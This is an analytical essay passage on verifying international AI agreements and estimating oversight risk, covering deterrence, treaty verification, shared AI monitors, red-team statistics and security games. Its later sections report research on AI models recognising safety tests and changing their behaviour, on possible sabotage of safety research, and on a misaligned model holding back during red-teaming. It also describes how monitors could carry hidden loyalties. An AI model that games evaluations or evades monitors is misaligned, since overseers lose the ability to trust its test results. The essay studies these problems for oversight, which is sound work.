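If the gain is nine times the loss L, q has to be at least 0.9. World dominance is a very large gain and a wrecked data centre is a limited loss, so the required q could be much closer to 1. The risk that sabotage leads to war increases L, which helps deterrence, but it also makes the threat of sabotage less believable, because the saboteur would be in the same war.

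AI Frontiers gives four reasons to doubt that the United States and China could observe each other this well.

Chips, computing power and data centres are the easiest to watch, but progress also depends on algorithms, model architectures and more efficient learning from data. Senior American policymakers said they were surprised when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, having spent considerably less than American developers had on frontier models.

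Progress could also be too fast for intelligence services to detect and confirm in time to act. The work may be spread over many laboratories, some with several sites. The United States alone has at least a dozen developers of frontier models.

Finally, espionage can itself provoke a conflict. An agent who can measure a rival's progress can probably steal its methods too, so the rival has good reason to treat the agent as a thief. The rival may also spread false information to look further behind than it is.

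The MAIM proposal acknowledges some of these difficulties. It calls on states to distinguish destabilising projects from ordinary AI services, and says AI-assisted verification should help once AI development no longer needs to be so centralised. AI Frontiers replies that those tools do not exist yet and may arrive too late. The objection seems strongest for a sudden breakthrough. A project that needs an enormous data centre for a year gives rivals time to find the building, though they would still have to work out what it was for.

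### Missed projects and false alarms

A state that relies on MAIM can miss a real bid for dominance or attack a harmless project. In AI Frontiers' example of a false alarm, American officials see China stockpiling advanced chips and start their sabotage plans, when China is actually preparing a national cloud-computing service.

Unless the evidence improves, reducing attacks on harmless projects means missing more of the dangerous ones, and vice versa. Suppose analysts combine everything they know about a project into one suspicion score. Harmless projects have scores that follow a bell curve centred on 0, dangerous ones have scores that follow a bell curve centred on 2, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1. The state attacks any project that scores above a cut-off.

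| Cut-off | Dangerous projects missed | Harmless projects attacked |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 7% | 31% |
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 1.5 | 31% | 7% |
| 2 | 50% | 2% |

Moving the cut-off reduces one error but increases the other, while better evidence can reduce both. If better evidence moved the centre of the dangerous projects' curve from 2 to 4, a state using a cut-off of 2 would miss only 2 per cent of dangerous projects and still attack only 2 per cent of harmless ones.

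Even a 2 per cent chance of error is high for a decision that governments make repeatedly. If two rivals each assessed one harmless project of the other's every month, with independent errors, the probability that at least one of them attacked by mistake within a year would be about 42 per cent. This figure is probably too high, because real assessments would reuse much of their evidence from month to month, but few governments would accept even a tenth of that risk.

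The best cut-off depends on what each error costs. If a missed project costs M and a mistaken attack costs F, attacking reduces the expected loss when the probability that the project is dangerous exceeds

F / (F + M).

If missing a dangerous project is nine times as bad as attacking a harmless one, the state should attack once the probability that a project is dangerous passes 10 per cent. At that threshold, nine out of ten attacks would hit harmless projects. Leaders who believe that a miss means permanent subjugation will set the threshold lower. Their rivals can do the same calculation. AI Frontiers describes the resulting spiral, in which each side expects to be attacked if it appears close to superintelligence and so has a reason to strike first.

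The formula also shows an advantage of inspection by consent. If an alarm results in a visit from inspectors, a mistake leads to some travel expenses and perhaps brief diplomatic embarrassment. With F that small, a state can reasonably ask for a visit when it sees only a 1 per cent chance that something is wrong.

### What an agreement could verify

Harack and colleagues designed their verification schemes to work under four pessimistic assumptions. They assume that developers can spread the training of a large model over many data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms may quickly increase what a given amount of computing can achieve. They also assume that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that future treaties may have to govern even that work in detail.

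Their assessment depends heavily on the type of agreement.

| Example of an agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Share specialised AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies in computing | No | Maybe |
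| Regulate computations in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The agency cares most about regulating computations in data centres. This is hard because the state has to show that its computations followed the rules without revealing the computations themselves. In its assessment, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes the ideal as a scheme that proves compliance while both sides keep their most important secrets.

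In outline, the proposed solution has a data centre's hardware produce cryptographic commitments as it runs. These are short strings calculated from data such as a model's code and parameters. A commitment does not reveal the data, but it lets the owner prove later that the data have not changed. The Prover then sends the encrypted data to a neutral data centre that both states built and guard together, where neither can read the other's data. Software there checks that the data match the commitments and tests whether the computations followed the rules. The Verifier can contribute secret tests, and only the results leave the building.

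States could start by producing the commitments with confidential-computing features that some leading AI chips already have. Alternatively, they could install new devices in a data centre's network to make commitments about all its traffic. Harack and colleagues think such devices might take as little as several months of focused effort to design, build and deploy, partly because factories could make them with older processes that both sides can check. They also say that nobody yet knows how difficult or expensive the network scheme would be at scale, so the estimate is best read as optimistic.

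Adding new functions to the AI chips themselves would be slower, because the new chips would take several years to become a meaningful share of the total. Nobody can verify the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so a rival might suspect a hidden function that no inspection could rule out.

Inspectors would have to examine all the relevant hardware and then monitor it continuously for tampering. States can also interview staff, which is quicker to arrange, but Harack and colleagues consider people too unreliable for an agreement to depend mainly on them. States would still need satellites and spies to look for undeclared sites. The researchers believe key states could have a robust system within a few years if they became serious about it.

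### A draft agreement on superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers consider human extinction a plausible result of building superintelligence too soon, has drafted a treaty that would need such a system. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

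The main rules limit the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. The coalition would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and could do smaller ones freely. These limits are strict enough that the treaty would have prohibited training DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

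To enforce the limits, the coalition would find existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and monitor how their owners use them. Owners would have to report their chips, and governments would check the reports against supply-chain records, electricity use and intelligence. Governments could also demand "challenge inspections" of suspicious places. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips until engineers developed tamper-resistant mechanisms that needed fewer visits. Outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, advanced Nvidia chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

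Under this last rule, a small unmonitored group of chips could break the approval rule fairly quickly, but it would take a long time to cross the most important threshold, 10^24 FLOP. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second at a precision commonly used for training. If training uses 40 per cent of that capacity, 16 chips need about 18 days to reach the approval threshold of 10^22 FLOP and about five years to reach 10^24.

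The draft would also restrict research into better training methods. Compliance with this is much harder to verify than a chip count, since a new algorithm can fit in a notebook. Scher and colleagues propose methods including interviews and whistleblowers. They acknowledge further drawbacks, including lost benefits from AI, possible leaks of sensitive information and some risk of authoritarian abuse.

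A treaty between the two leading powers would not be enough by itself. Scher and colleagues estimate that without global enforcement, the next country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They propose that treaty members offer other states security and access to AI infrastructure, pressure those that refuse, and disrupt dangerous projects if necessary. Members would then face the same difficulty as under MAIM, because they would have to judge a project in a country outside the agreement from a distance before deciding whether to disrupt it.

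Other designs would restrict AI development less than a ban. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a computing threshold above which developers would face rigorous oversight, with an international network of AI safety institutes supervising audits of their models, information security and governance. The auditors' job would be harder, because they would have to judge whether a model was safe, whereas under a ban they would mainly have to establish whether somebody had trained one.

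### The comparison with nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, has spent decades checking what states do with a dangerous technology. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines the agency's mechanisms one by one for lessons about AI.

IAEA inspectors count nuclear material much as accountants count money. A state declares what each facility holds, and the inspectors weigh and sample the material, seal containers and install cameras. They then calculate the "material unaccounted for":

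opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

A result well above the measurement error suggests that some material has gone missing.

The IAEA's detection goals specify an amount of nuclear material and a time limit. The amount is roughly what a state would need for one bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The time limit depends on how quickly the state could turn the material into a weapon. The limit is traditionally one month for separated plutonium, three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium.

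A similar goal for AI would be to find hidden chips before they finished a prohibited training run. On the same assumptions as before, 1,000 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 29 days, and 10,000 would reach it in about three days. Inspectors would have about a month to find the 1,000 chips, which would have cost about $31 million at 2025 prices.

Small accounting errors can hide large quantities of plutonium or AI chips. If a plant processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. If the world had 10 million advanced AI chips and governments lost track of 1 per cent, the 100,000 missing chips could fill 100 sites of 1,000 each.

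The comparison with nuclear inspection fails in several ways. Eight kilograms of plutonium is dangerous whatever its owner says it is for, but the same chips can be used for permitted work one day and prohibited training the next, so counting them is not enough. Nuclear work also tends to leave physical traces, which inspectors can find by wiping surfaces and analysing the dust. A computation leaves no comparable evidence unless somebody records it at the time.

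The amount of fissile material needed for a bomb changes slowly, if at all, whereas better algorithms keep reducing the computing needed for a dangerous model. A trained model is also a file, so a state that surrenders a stolen one can keep a copy, which it can't do with plutonium.

Chips are easier to monitor than uranium in some ways. Only a few companies can make advanced chips, which makes new production easier to track. Cryptographic commitments can also prove facts about a computation without revealing it, and uranium has no equivalent to this.

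Nuclear inspections can also miss undeclared sites. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA regularly inspected Iraq's declared facilities while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme elsewhere. The discovery led to the Additional Protocol, which requires states that accept it to give inspectors more information and wider access.

### A monitor that both rivals accept

Much of this checking would involve more data than people could read, so states would probably want AI systems to do some of it. Whether an AI monitor counts as trusted depends on the overseer, and each government would suspect that the other had tampered with it.

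The neutral data centre solves part of this problem. Commitments can prove that the monitor running today is the same one that both sides examined last month, but not that it was trustworthy then. Engineers from both countries can read ordinary software line by line, but nobody can yet read a large model's parameters well enough to rule out a hidden loyalty. Each side could bring secret test cases, making it harder to rig the monitor to pass. The state under inspection might then worry that the tests were designed to extract its secrets. Harack and colleagues suggest "meta-evaluations", which check that a private test does what its owner claims, but they accept that these may never be perfect.

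A less ambitious approach is for each state to use its own monitor. Scher and colleagues' draft supports separate American and Chinese verification for a similar reason. Suppose each monitor misses 10 per cent of violations and flags 5 per cent of harmless cases, and that their errors are independent.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Violations missed | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Either monitor flags the case | 1% | 9.75% |
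| Both monitors flag the case | 19% | 0.25% |

Acting on an alarm from either monitor is also safer against tampering. A government that corrupts its own monitor cannot suppress an alarm from the other government's monitor. It can still make false accusations, but these are tolerable if an alarm leads only to an inspection. If both monitors had to agree, either government could protect its own secret project by silencing its own monitor. The figures would be worse if the two models missed the same things, as current models often do, and worse still if each model were loyal to something other than its own government.

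Rivals could also use ordinary programs instead of an AI's judgment for simple tasks such as counting chips or adding up FLOP, since both sides can inspect such programs. They would then need an AI monitor only for harder questions, such as whether a computation described as weather forecasting was really training a language model. Rivals therefore seem more likely to accept a shared AI monitor for narrow questions like this than for deciding which of their projects are dangerous.

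### Why a few computing sites are easier to watch

The best reply to the difficulties of society-wide surveillance is that a government worried about dangerous AI needs to watch only the places with enough chips to train a dangerous model. These are expensive buildings full of specialised equipment that only a few companies can make. The buildings' owners can agree in advance to meters, seals and inspectors.

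The base rate is also far more favourable. Suppose an agreement covers 1,000 sites, one of which is breaking the rules, and inspectors use a monitor as good as the agency's original one, which had a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent. Each round of checks would produce about one false alarm and one real one. Half the alarms would be real, compared with one in 10,000 when the agency watches the whole economy, and a small team could investigate them all.

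Inside a declared site, inspectors can regain most of the control available in a laboratory setting. They can see the hardware, protect the records, and perhaps require approval before a large training run begins. Such inspections largely work for large AI projects in states that consent to them, but they do not address other catastrophic threats, such as a laboratory that is preparing a pathogen and needs no data centre.

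The coalition's monitoring would be less effective if training needed less computing. If the computing needed for a given capability halved every year, then after five years 16 chips could do in about eight weeks what once took them five years. The coalition could lower its limits in response, but it would then have to monitor many more sites, including universities and small companies. Spreading training across many data centres, which Harack and colleagues assume developers can do, would have the same effect. They also point out that the most powerful consumer graphics chips, which people own in very large numbers, are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips.

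Hidden sites are the other main weakness. A site with 1,000 H100s would draw about 1.4 megawatts, including cooling, which is not unusual for a factory or a hospital. One with 100,000 would draw about 140 megawatts and be far harder to disguise. If inspectors have a 99 per cent chance of catching a violation at a declared site, but intelligence services have only a 30 per cent chance of finding a hidden site, a government that intends to cheat will build a hidden one.

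Both weaknesses will probably get worse. Scher and colleagues warn that the spread of hardware, looser supply chains and AI systems that speed up AI research could eventually make robust verification impossible. They believe their agreement would be technically sufficient if states implemented it today, but say the political will does not exist.

### Talks between the United States and China

The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI risks, but they have announced nothing like a verification regime. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House calls the dialogue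 the "Super Intelligence Dialogue".

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the American side of the US-China dialogue on AI, and Vice-Premier He Lifeng leads the Chinese side. A Taiwanese report, 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, gave 27 November as the date of the next round. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, Bessent said the aims include preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice for testing advanced models, and alerting each other to serious incidents.

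Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xi's public position is similar. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua's account that he wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control.

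The US-China understanding on human control of military AI does not appear in any written statement released after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Compliance would also be very hard to verify, since Harack and colleagues rate AI-enabled weapons as the least verifiable subject they examined after five years of effort.

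Current politics don't favor inspections either. VOA quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. China's account of the Shenzhen meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but the United States had announced new restrictions on China's access to AI technology only days earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship can currently support.

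The incident channel also needs institutions that do not fully exist. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its large AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on, and would probably need technical staff to do so.

A working channel could still prevent some false alarms. If an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and shut down a Chinese hospital, a prompt call from the US government might persuade the Chinese government that the shutdown was an accident. The channel would be much less useful for finding secret projects, because each government decides what to report.

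## Red-team estimates and many different attackers

An agency cannot count the secret projects it misses, at home or abroad, but it can estimate their number from its red team's success rate, as a developer does.

### What a red team can establish

Let h(π) be the probability that an attack policy π succeeds. A red team tries as many policies as it can and reports the success rate of the best one it finds, π_R. The worst case is the highest value of h over all possible policies. The red team's policy is one of them, so

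h(π_R) ≤ max h(π).

The search therefore gives only a lower bound on the worst case. If the red team tries three policies that succeed 2, 5 and 12 per cent of the time, the worst case is at least 12 per cent, but an untried policy might succeed 40 per cent of the time.

Overseers want an upper bound on the risk, which takes a further premise. If π_A is the policy that the real adversary will use, the premise is

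h(π_A) ≤ h(π_R).

The red team has to be at least as good as the real adversary, but it does not have to find the worst possible attack, because the adversary may not find it either.

A developer has fairly good reasons to accept this premise. It can use its own model as the red team, as Shah and colleagues describe, so the red team has roughly the adversary's abilities. It can also tell the red team exactly how the protocol works and let it learn from its failures, while a misaligned model in real use might get only one attempt. The main weakness is that a misaligned model might hold back when its developer asks it to attack.

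The agency cannot copy its adversaries. Its red team consists of employees who have a limited budget and must obey the law. They may be much better than a careless company and much worse than a foreign intelligence service.

Even a developer's results depend on who attacks the model. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) includes adversarial auditing, in which AI agents search for a model's failures, among the company's methods. According to РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*, the results depend on the auditors' access and resources and do not show how often the failures occur in real use.

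A success rate also means little unless we know how many tries the attacker had. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) says that sophisticated attackers could get past AI models' safeguards about half the time if they had ten tries. If the tries are independent and equally likely to work, each has about a 6.7 per cent chance of success, and an attacker with 100 tries has a 99.9 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

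In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, a crowd invited to attack AI models made more than 60,000 successful attacks. A similar competition would probably find more weaknesses in an agency's monitoring than a small staff could, but the agency would have to show strangers how that monitoring works.

### Trials without a failure

Suppose a red team makes n independent attempts and none succeeds. If the true success rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This falls to 5 per cent when np is about 3. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is therefore about

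3/n.

With 3,000 trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1 per cent. That allows up to ten failures a day for a laboratory model that takes 10,000 actions a day, and up to 1 million for the agency's 1 billion daily actions.

The true number might still be zero, but the trials can't rule out a million. The agency would need 3 billion trials without a failure to lower the bound to one-billionth, or one failure a day.

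The figure is much better if each trial is a planted violation. The bound then applies only to real violations. The example has 100 of these a day, so a bound of 0.1 per cent allows one missed violation every ten days. But this assumes that the planted violations are like a random sample of what real violators will do, and a red team can only plant violations it has thought of.

The trials also have to be independent. If the 3,000 attempts are small variations on 30 ideas, and whatever stops one variation of an idea stops the others, the agency has in effect made about 30 trials, and the bound is about 10 per cent.

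### A population of attackers

A laboratory's red team usually has one adversary to imitate, but the agency has many. Suppose that actors of type i make w_i serious attempts in a decade, and that each attempt succeeds with probability r_i. The expected number of successes is

R = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + … + w_k r_k.

The numbers in this table are invented to show how the sum behaves.

| Type of actor | Attempts in a decade | Probability of success | Expected successes |
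|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 100 | 1% | 1.0 |
| Organised groups | 20 | 5% | 1.0 |
| Companies | 5 | 20% | 1.0 |
| States | 1 | 50% | 0.5 |
| Total | 126 | | 3.5 |

A red team about as good as an organised group would measure a success rate of 5 per cent. That rate is too high for individuals and too low for companies and states. Applying it to all 126 attempts would give 6.3 expected successes. With a different mix of attackers, the same 5 per cent could seriously underestimate the overall success rate.

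The weights are uncertain because the agency sees only the attempts it detects. If companies make 15 attempts instead of five, the total rises from 3.5 to 5.5. The probability of rare catastrophes is also hard to estimate from past records. Thirty years without one shows only, with 95 per cent confidence, that the annual probability is below about 10 per cent, and even this assumes that the danger stayed constant.

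The list may also be incomplete. A list from ten years ago might well have omitted AI systems that act without human instruction. If such systems made ten attempts in a decade and 30 per cent succeeded, they would add three successes, nearly doubling the total.

Attackers' abilities can also change quickly. If a new open-weight model raises individuals' chance of success from 1 to 5 per cent, the total rises from 3.5 to 7.5, even if nobody's intentions change.

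The agency's red team may not have the tools that its adversaries have. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* describes reports that the White House asked the two companies in September 2026 not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) until American authorities had tested them. The companies had not confirmed this. According to a letter from AISI's director, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 earlier that month without giving any organisation outside the United States access to it. AISI is one of the best-connected testing bodies, so a mid-sized country's agency could expect to wait at least as long.

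A developer that is unsure about its adversary can assume the strongest plausible one. If the agency did this, it would treat all 126 attempts as though a state had made them, and expect 63 successes. That estimate is cautious, but it would lead the agency to spend as much on stopping each amateur as on stopping a state, and to scrutinize many harmless people just as closely.

### How watched parties adapt

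Suppose smugglers send 90 illegal shipments a month through a country's northern port and ten through its southern port. The country's one team of inspectors finds 90 per cent of the illegal shipments at whichever port it is watching. Based on past records, the team expects to find 81 shipments a month if it stays in the north. But once the smugglers learn where the team is, they switch to the southern port, and the team finds almost nothing.

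The economist Robert Lucas made a general version of this argument in 1976. Economists had been using past data to predict the effects of new policies. Lucas objected that people choose their behaviour partly in response to policy, so a pattern that held under one policy may disappear under another. The prediction can then fail even if the data were accurate and correctly analysed.

Machine-learning researchers study a similar effect called "performative prediction", in which people who act on a prediction can change what it was supposed to predict. Perdomo and colleagues formalised it in 2020, according to *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026).

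Let θ be the agency's monitoring rule and D(θ) the behaviour of the watched parties under that rule. Before the launch, a red team can estimate the rule's error rate on D(θ₀), the existing behaviour under the current rule θ₀. After the launch, the relevant error rate is the one on D(θ), which nobody has observed yet.

The agency could update its rule whenever behaviour changed. If this process settles, it reaches what Perdomo and colleagues call performative stability, where the current rule is the best one for the behaviour it produces. But a rule could be stable because every remaining violator has switched to behaviour that no available rule can detect.

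*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats the launch of a predictive model as an intervention, much like a new policy. It studies cases where a prediction about someone affects the outcome but not the information used to make the prediction. The agency has a harder problem, because a company that expects scrutiny can change both its conduct and its records.

Adaptation can also help the agency, since some parties will give up their plans once they know about the monitoring. A red-team estimate may then be too pessimistic. But a fall in detected violations looks much the same whether people have stopped or become harder to find.

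A laboratory has an easier task because a model's parameters change only when the developer changes them, and the developer can repeat the red-team exercise each time. The agency gets no such notice when its adversaries learn something. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* recommends that institutions engage continuously instead of seeking an equilibrium, which for the agency would mean repeating its estimates indefinitely and doubting old ones.

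### Models that recognise tests

An AI system that can tell a test from real use can adapt much faster than a smuggler, because it can change its behaviour during the test itself. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* reports that frontier models are increasingly able to recognise tests and adjust their behaviour. The underlying study drew on interviews with 25 experts, who disagreed about how much researchers can learn from scenarios designed to bring out misbehaviour. Taylor (2026), in *Loss of Oversight*, summarises the same study and warns that such test-gaming already threatens the validity of some alignment audits.

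AISI has tried to make its tests more realistic. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models in a simulated AI company, where each worked as a research assistant and had opportunities to sabotage safety research. For comparison, the researchers also ran ordinary coding tasks in the simulation and asked models to distinguish the results from records of real use. The best model was right only 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

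The models could still distinguish the sabotage scenarios from real use. They often noticed that the work was more sensitive than usual, and making the simulation more realistic cannot easily hide this. Souly and colleagues point out that this may not matter if the models' real work is equally sensitive, because they would then suspect a test in both settings. For rare catastrophes, however, the sensitive situation may almost never arise outside a test.

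They found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models, but they acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when it was highly confident that nobody would catch it, or under some condition they had not tested. More trials of the same scenarios would not rule out either possibility.

Newer models may be better at spotting tests. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI testing in which Anthropic's Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for its predecessor. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research also found this ability in the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

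Suppose 3,000 trials produce no failures, which gives a 95 per cent upper bound of 0.1 per cent on the failure rate. If the model recognises 80 per cent of tests and always behaves well when it does, only 600 of those trials provide any information, and the bound rises to 0.5 per cent. If the model recognises every test, no number of trials can provide a bound.

Recognising a test does not always make a model behave better, though. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how well six OpenAI models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

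How the models interpreted the test's aim seems to have mattered most. According to Infobae, they succeeded in 61.3 per cent of attempts when they identified the aim correctly, but in only 22.8 per cent when they mistook it for resisting malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Only mentioning an evaluation made no significant difference, while naming the right or wrong aim shifted the results substantially in opposite directions. The test only approximated real cases, and the sample was small, with six models from one company.

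The size of the effect also varies. Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* describes an experiment that gave ten models a rule to follow in everyday dilemmas. Compliance changed by about 5 to 50 percentage points depending on whether the instructions suggested that someone might monitor the answers. About a quarter of the variation was associated with the specific combination of model and value at stake (such as sympathy or autonomy).

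A red-team estimate for an AI adversary can therefore be too high or too low, and a correction measured on one model may not work for another. The agency would at least need to compare behaviour in tests with real behaviour, as Hsu and Arnesen did with anonymised records from OpenAI's own programming tool, but it would have no such records from a secret project.

This comparison may also become harder to make. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several properties that let overseers monitor AI systems were weakening in its tests.

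### Harms from many actors together

The sum over types of actor leaves out harm that no single actor causes alone. Suppose 100,000 households let AI agents charge their cars, and all the agents start at the cheapest minute of the night. If each charger draws 7 kilowatts, demand jumps by 700 megawatts, roughly the output of a large power station. This could cause a blackout even though no agent has broken a rule, and a red team that tested the agents one at a time would have found nothing wrong.

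Competition can have similar effects. Ten AI companies might each shorten their safety tests slightly because the others have. Together they may release far riskier systems than any of them wanted, even though each decision may look reasonable and the agency could correctly conclude that no one is guilty.

To include such harms, one has to add a term for interactions:

R = Σ w_i r_i + I.

Red teams cannot estimate I by testing every combination of agents, because a thousand kinds of agent can form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. Some failures may also appear only when thousands of copies act at once.

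Simulations of whole markets would cover some of this if the simulated agents behaved like real ones. Overseers can also monitor totals, such as the load on an electricity grid or the speed of withdrawals from a bank. A grid operator can limit demand without knowing why it is rising. The circuit breakers that Tomašev and colleagues propose for agent markets would work similarly. AISI also lists communication between AI systems as one of four areas where overseers can look for trouble. These measures work best for harms that show up in a total while there is still time to respond.

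### Security games

The most developed method of planning against several types of attacker comes from game theory. In a security game, a defender has too few guards to cover every target. The usual version is a leader-follower model, or Stackelberg game, in which the defender first commits to a random patrol schedule. The attacker learns how often each target is guarded, then strikes where the expected gain is highest. The defender plans for this response, so the model already allows for one kind of adaptation.

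Suppose one patrol protects two airport terminals, A and B. An attacker gains 3 from striking A when it is unguarded, 1 from striking B when it is unguarded, and nothing from striking a guarded terminal. If the patrol spends a share c of its time at A, the attacker expects to gain

3(1 − c) at A, and c at B.

The best schedule makes the attacker's expected gains at the two terminals equal, which gives c = 0.75 and an expected gain of 0.75 at either terminal. If the patrol always stayed at A, the attacker would gain 1 by striking B. If it divided its time equally, the attacker would expect to gain 1.5 by striking A.

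When there are several types of attacker, the defender assigns a probability to each type and chooses the schedule with the lowest expected loss. Suppose some attackers have the preferences above, while others gain 1 from A and 3 from B. The defender's loss equals the attacker's gain.

| Patrol's time at A | Expected loss if 90% of attackers prefer A | Expected loss if 10% of attackers prefer A |
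|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 25% | 2.1 | 0.9 |

A defender who knows the probabilities can reduce the expected loss to 0.9, while one who has them the wrong way round has an expected loss of 2.1. Dividing the time equally gives 1.5 whatever the mix of attackers, so it is a sensible choice for a defender who knows very little about them. The game shows how to use the probabilities, but they are the same weights as before and are still unknown.

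Los Angeles International Airport began using a security game called ARMOR in 2007 to plan its patrols. *AI for Social Impact* (2020) says that, as far as its creators knew, ARMOR was the first deployed use of game theory for operational security recommendations. The creators consulted airport safety experts at length to estimate what an attacker would gain and the defender would lose at each target. They also had extensive data on passenger numbers by time and place.

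Other American security services adopted similar systems. According to *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016), the Federal Air Marshal Service has used IRIS since 2009 to schedule its officers, and the Coast Guard has used PROTECT to plan patrols in ports such as Boston, New York and Los Angeles. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) describes GUARDS, which the Transportation Security Administration was testing for possible use at more than 400 airports.

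Evidence that these systems prevent attacks is much weaker than one might expect from the list of users. The Los Angeles police kept ARMOR for ten years after internal evaluations, but its creators found it especially hard to evaluate because security incidents were rare. If an airport had no attacks under either the old schedule or the new one, its attack record shows very little about which schedule is better.

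As of 2016, *Human-Agent Decision-making* counted only one system as truly evaluated in the field: TRUSTS, which was built for public transport. Its developers ran separate experiments on fare evasion, crime and counter-terrorism patrols. They found that defenders did better when the model allowed for adversaries who do not always make the best choice. Earlier projects had concentrated on counter-terrorism, where researchers could not run controlled experiments against real adversaries.

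Fare evasion is easy to study because it happens every day and inspectors can count it. Developers can compare schedules, see how people respond and correct the model. The agency could do the same for frequent minor violations, such as late declarations of chip purchases. It would learn much less about people planning a catastrophe, whose attempts are rare and may not resemble minor violations.

An airport also has a known list of terminals, but nobody has a complete list of the ways a society could suffer a catastrophe. A schedule that is optimal for every listed target can leave a missing one unprotected. The leader-follower model also assumes that attackers can observe the defender's strategy, which is uncertain. If they cannot, a model in which both sides choose without seeing the other's choice may fit better. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* includes an example where the two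 models have different solutions.

Security games therefore seem most useful to the agency for a limited job with known targets, such as deciding which ports or declared data centres to inspect next. They give it a systematic way to avoid predictable patrols, and to use them its officers have to write down their beliefs about the attackers. The officers can then see which beliefs matter and try to check them.

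### Random audits

An agency that audits uniformly at random does not need a model of the attacker. It gives every action the same chance of an audit, whether a smuggler, a state or an AI system is behind it. Adversaries who know the rule still cannot predict which actions the auditors will choose. In the two-port example, inspectors who choose a port at random each day find about 45 per cent of illegal shipments, whichever port the smugglers prefer.

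This robustness depends on two conditions. The auditors must recognise a violation when they examine it, and the action must be in the pool from which they draw their sample. If d is the probability that they recognise a violation and s the probability that it is in the pool, the chance of catching a given attempt is

q = s × d × audits / actions.

The agency's earlier figure of 0.05 per cent assumes that both conditions hold perfectly. If s is 0.8 and d is 0.5, it falls to 0.02 per cent.

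Attackers' abilities still affect the estimate through s and d. A state can probably disguise a project better than an individual can, and it may be able to keep the whole project out of the records that the agency samples. Random selection prevents an adversary from exploiting how cases are chosen, but it doesn't remove these advantages.

Random audits within the pool also provide evidence that a red team cannot. Suppose the agency does 500,000 random audits a day for a year and finds no violations. By the 3/n rule, those 182.5 million trials give a 95 per cent upper bound of about 16 violations a day among the 1 billion actions. This bound covers only violations that the auditors would have recognised, but it includes those the red team hadn't thought of, because the sample comes from what people actually did.

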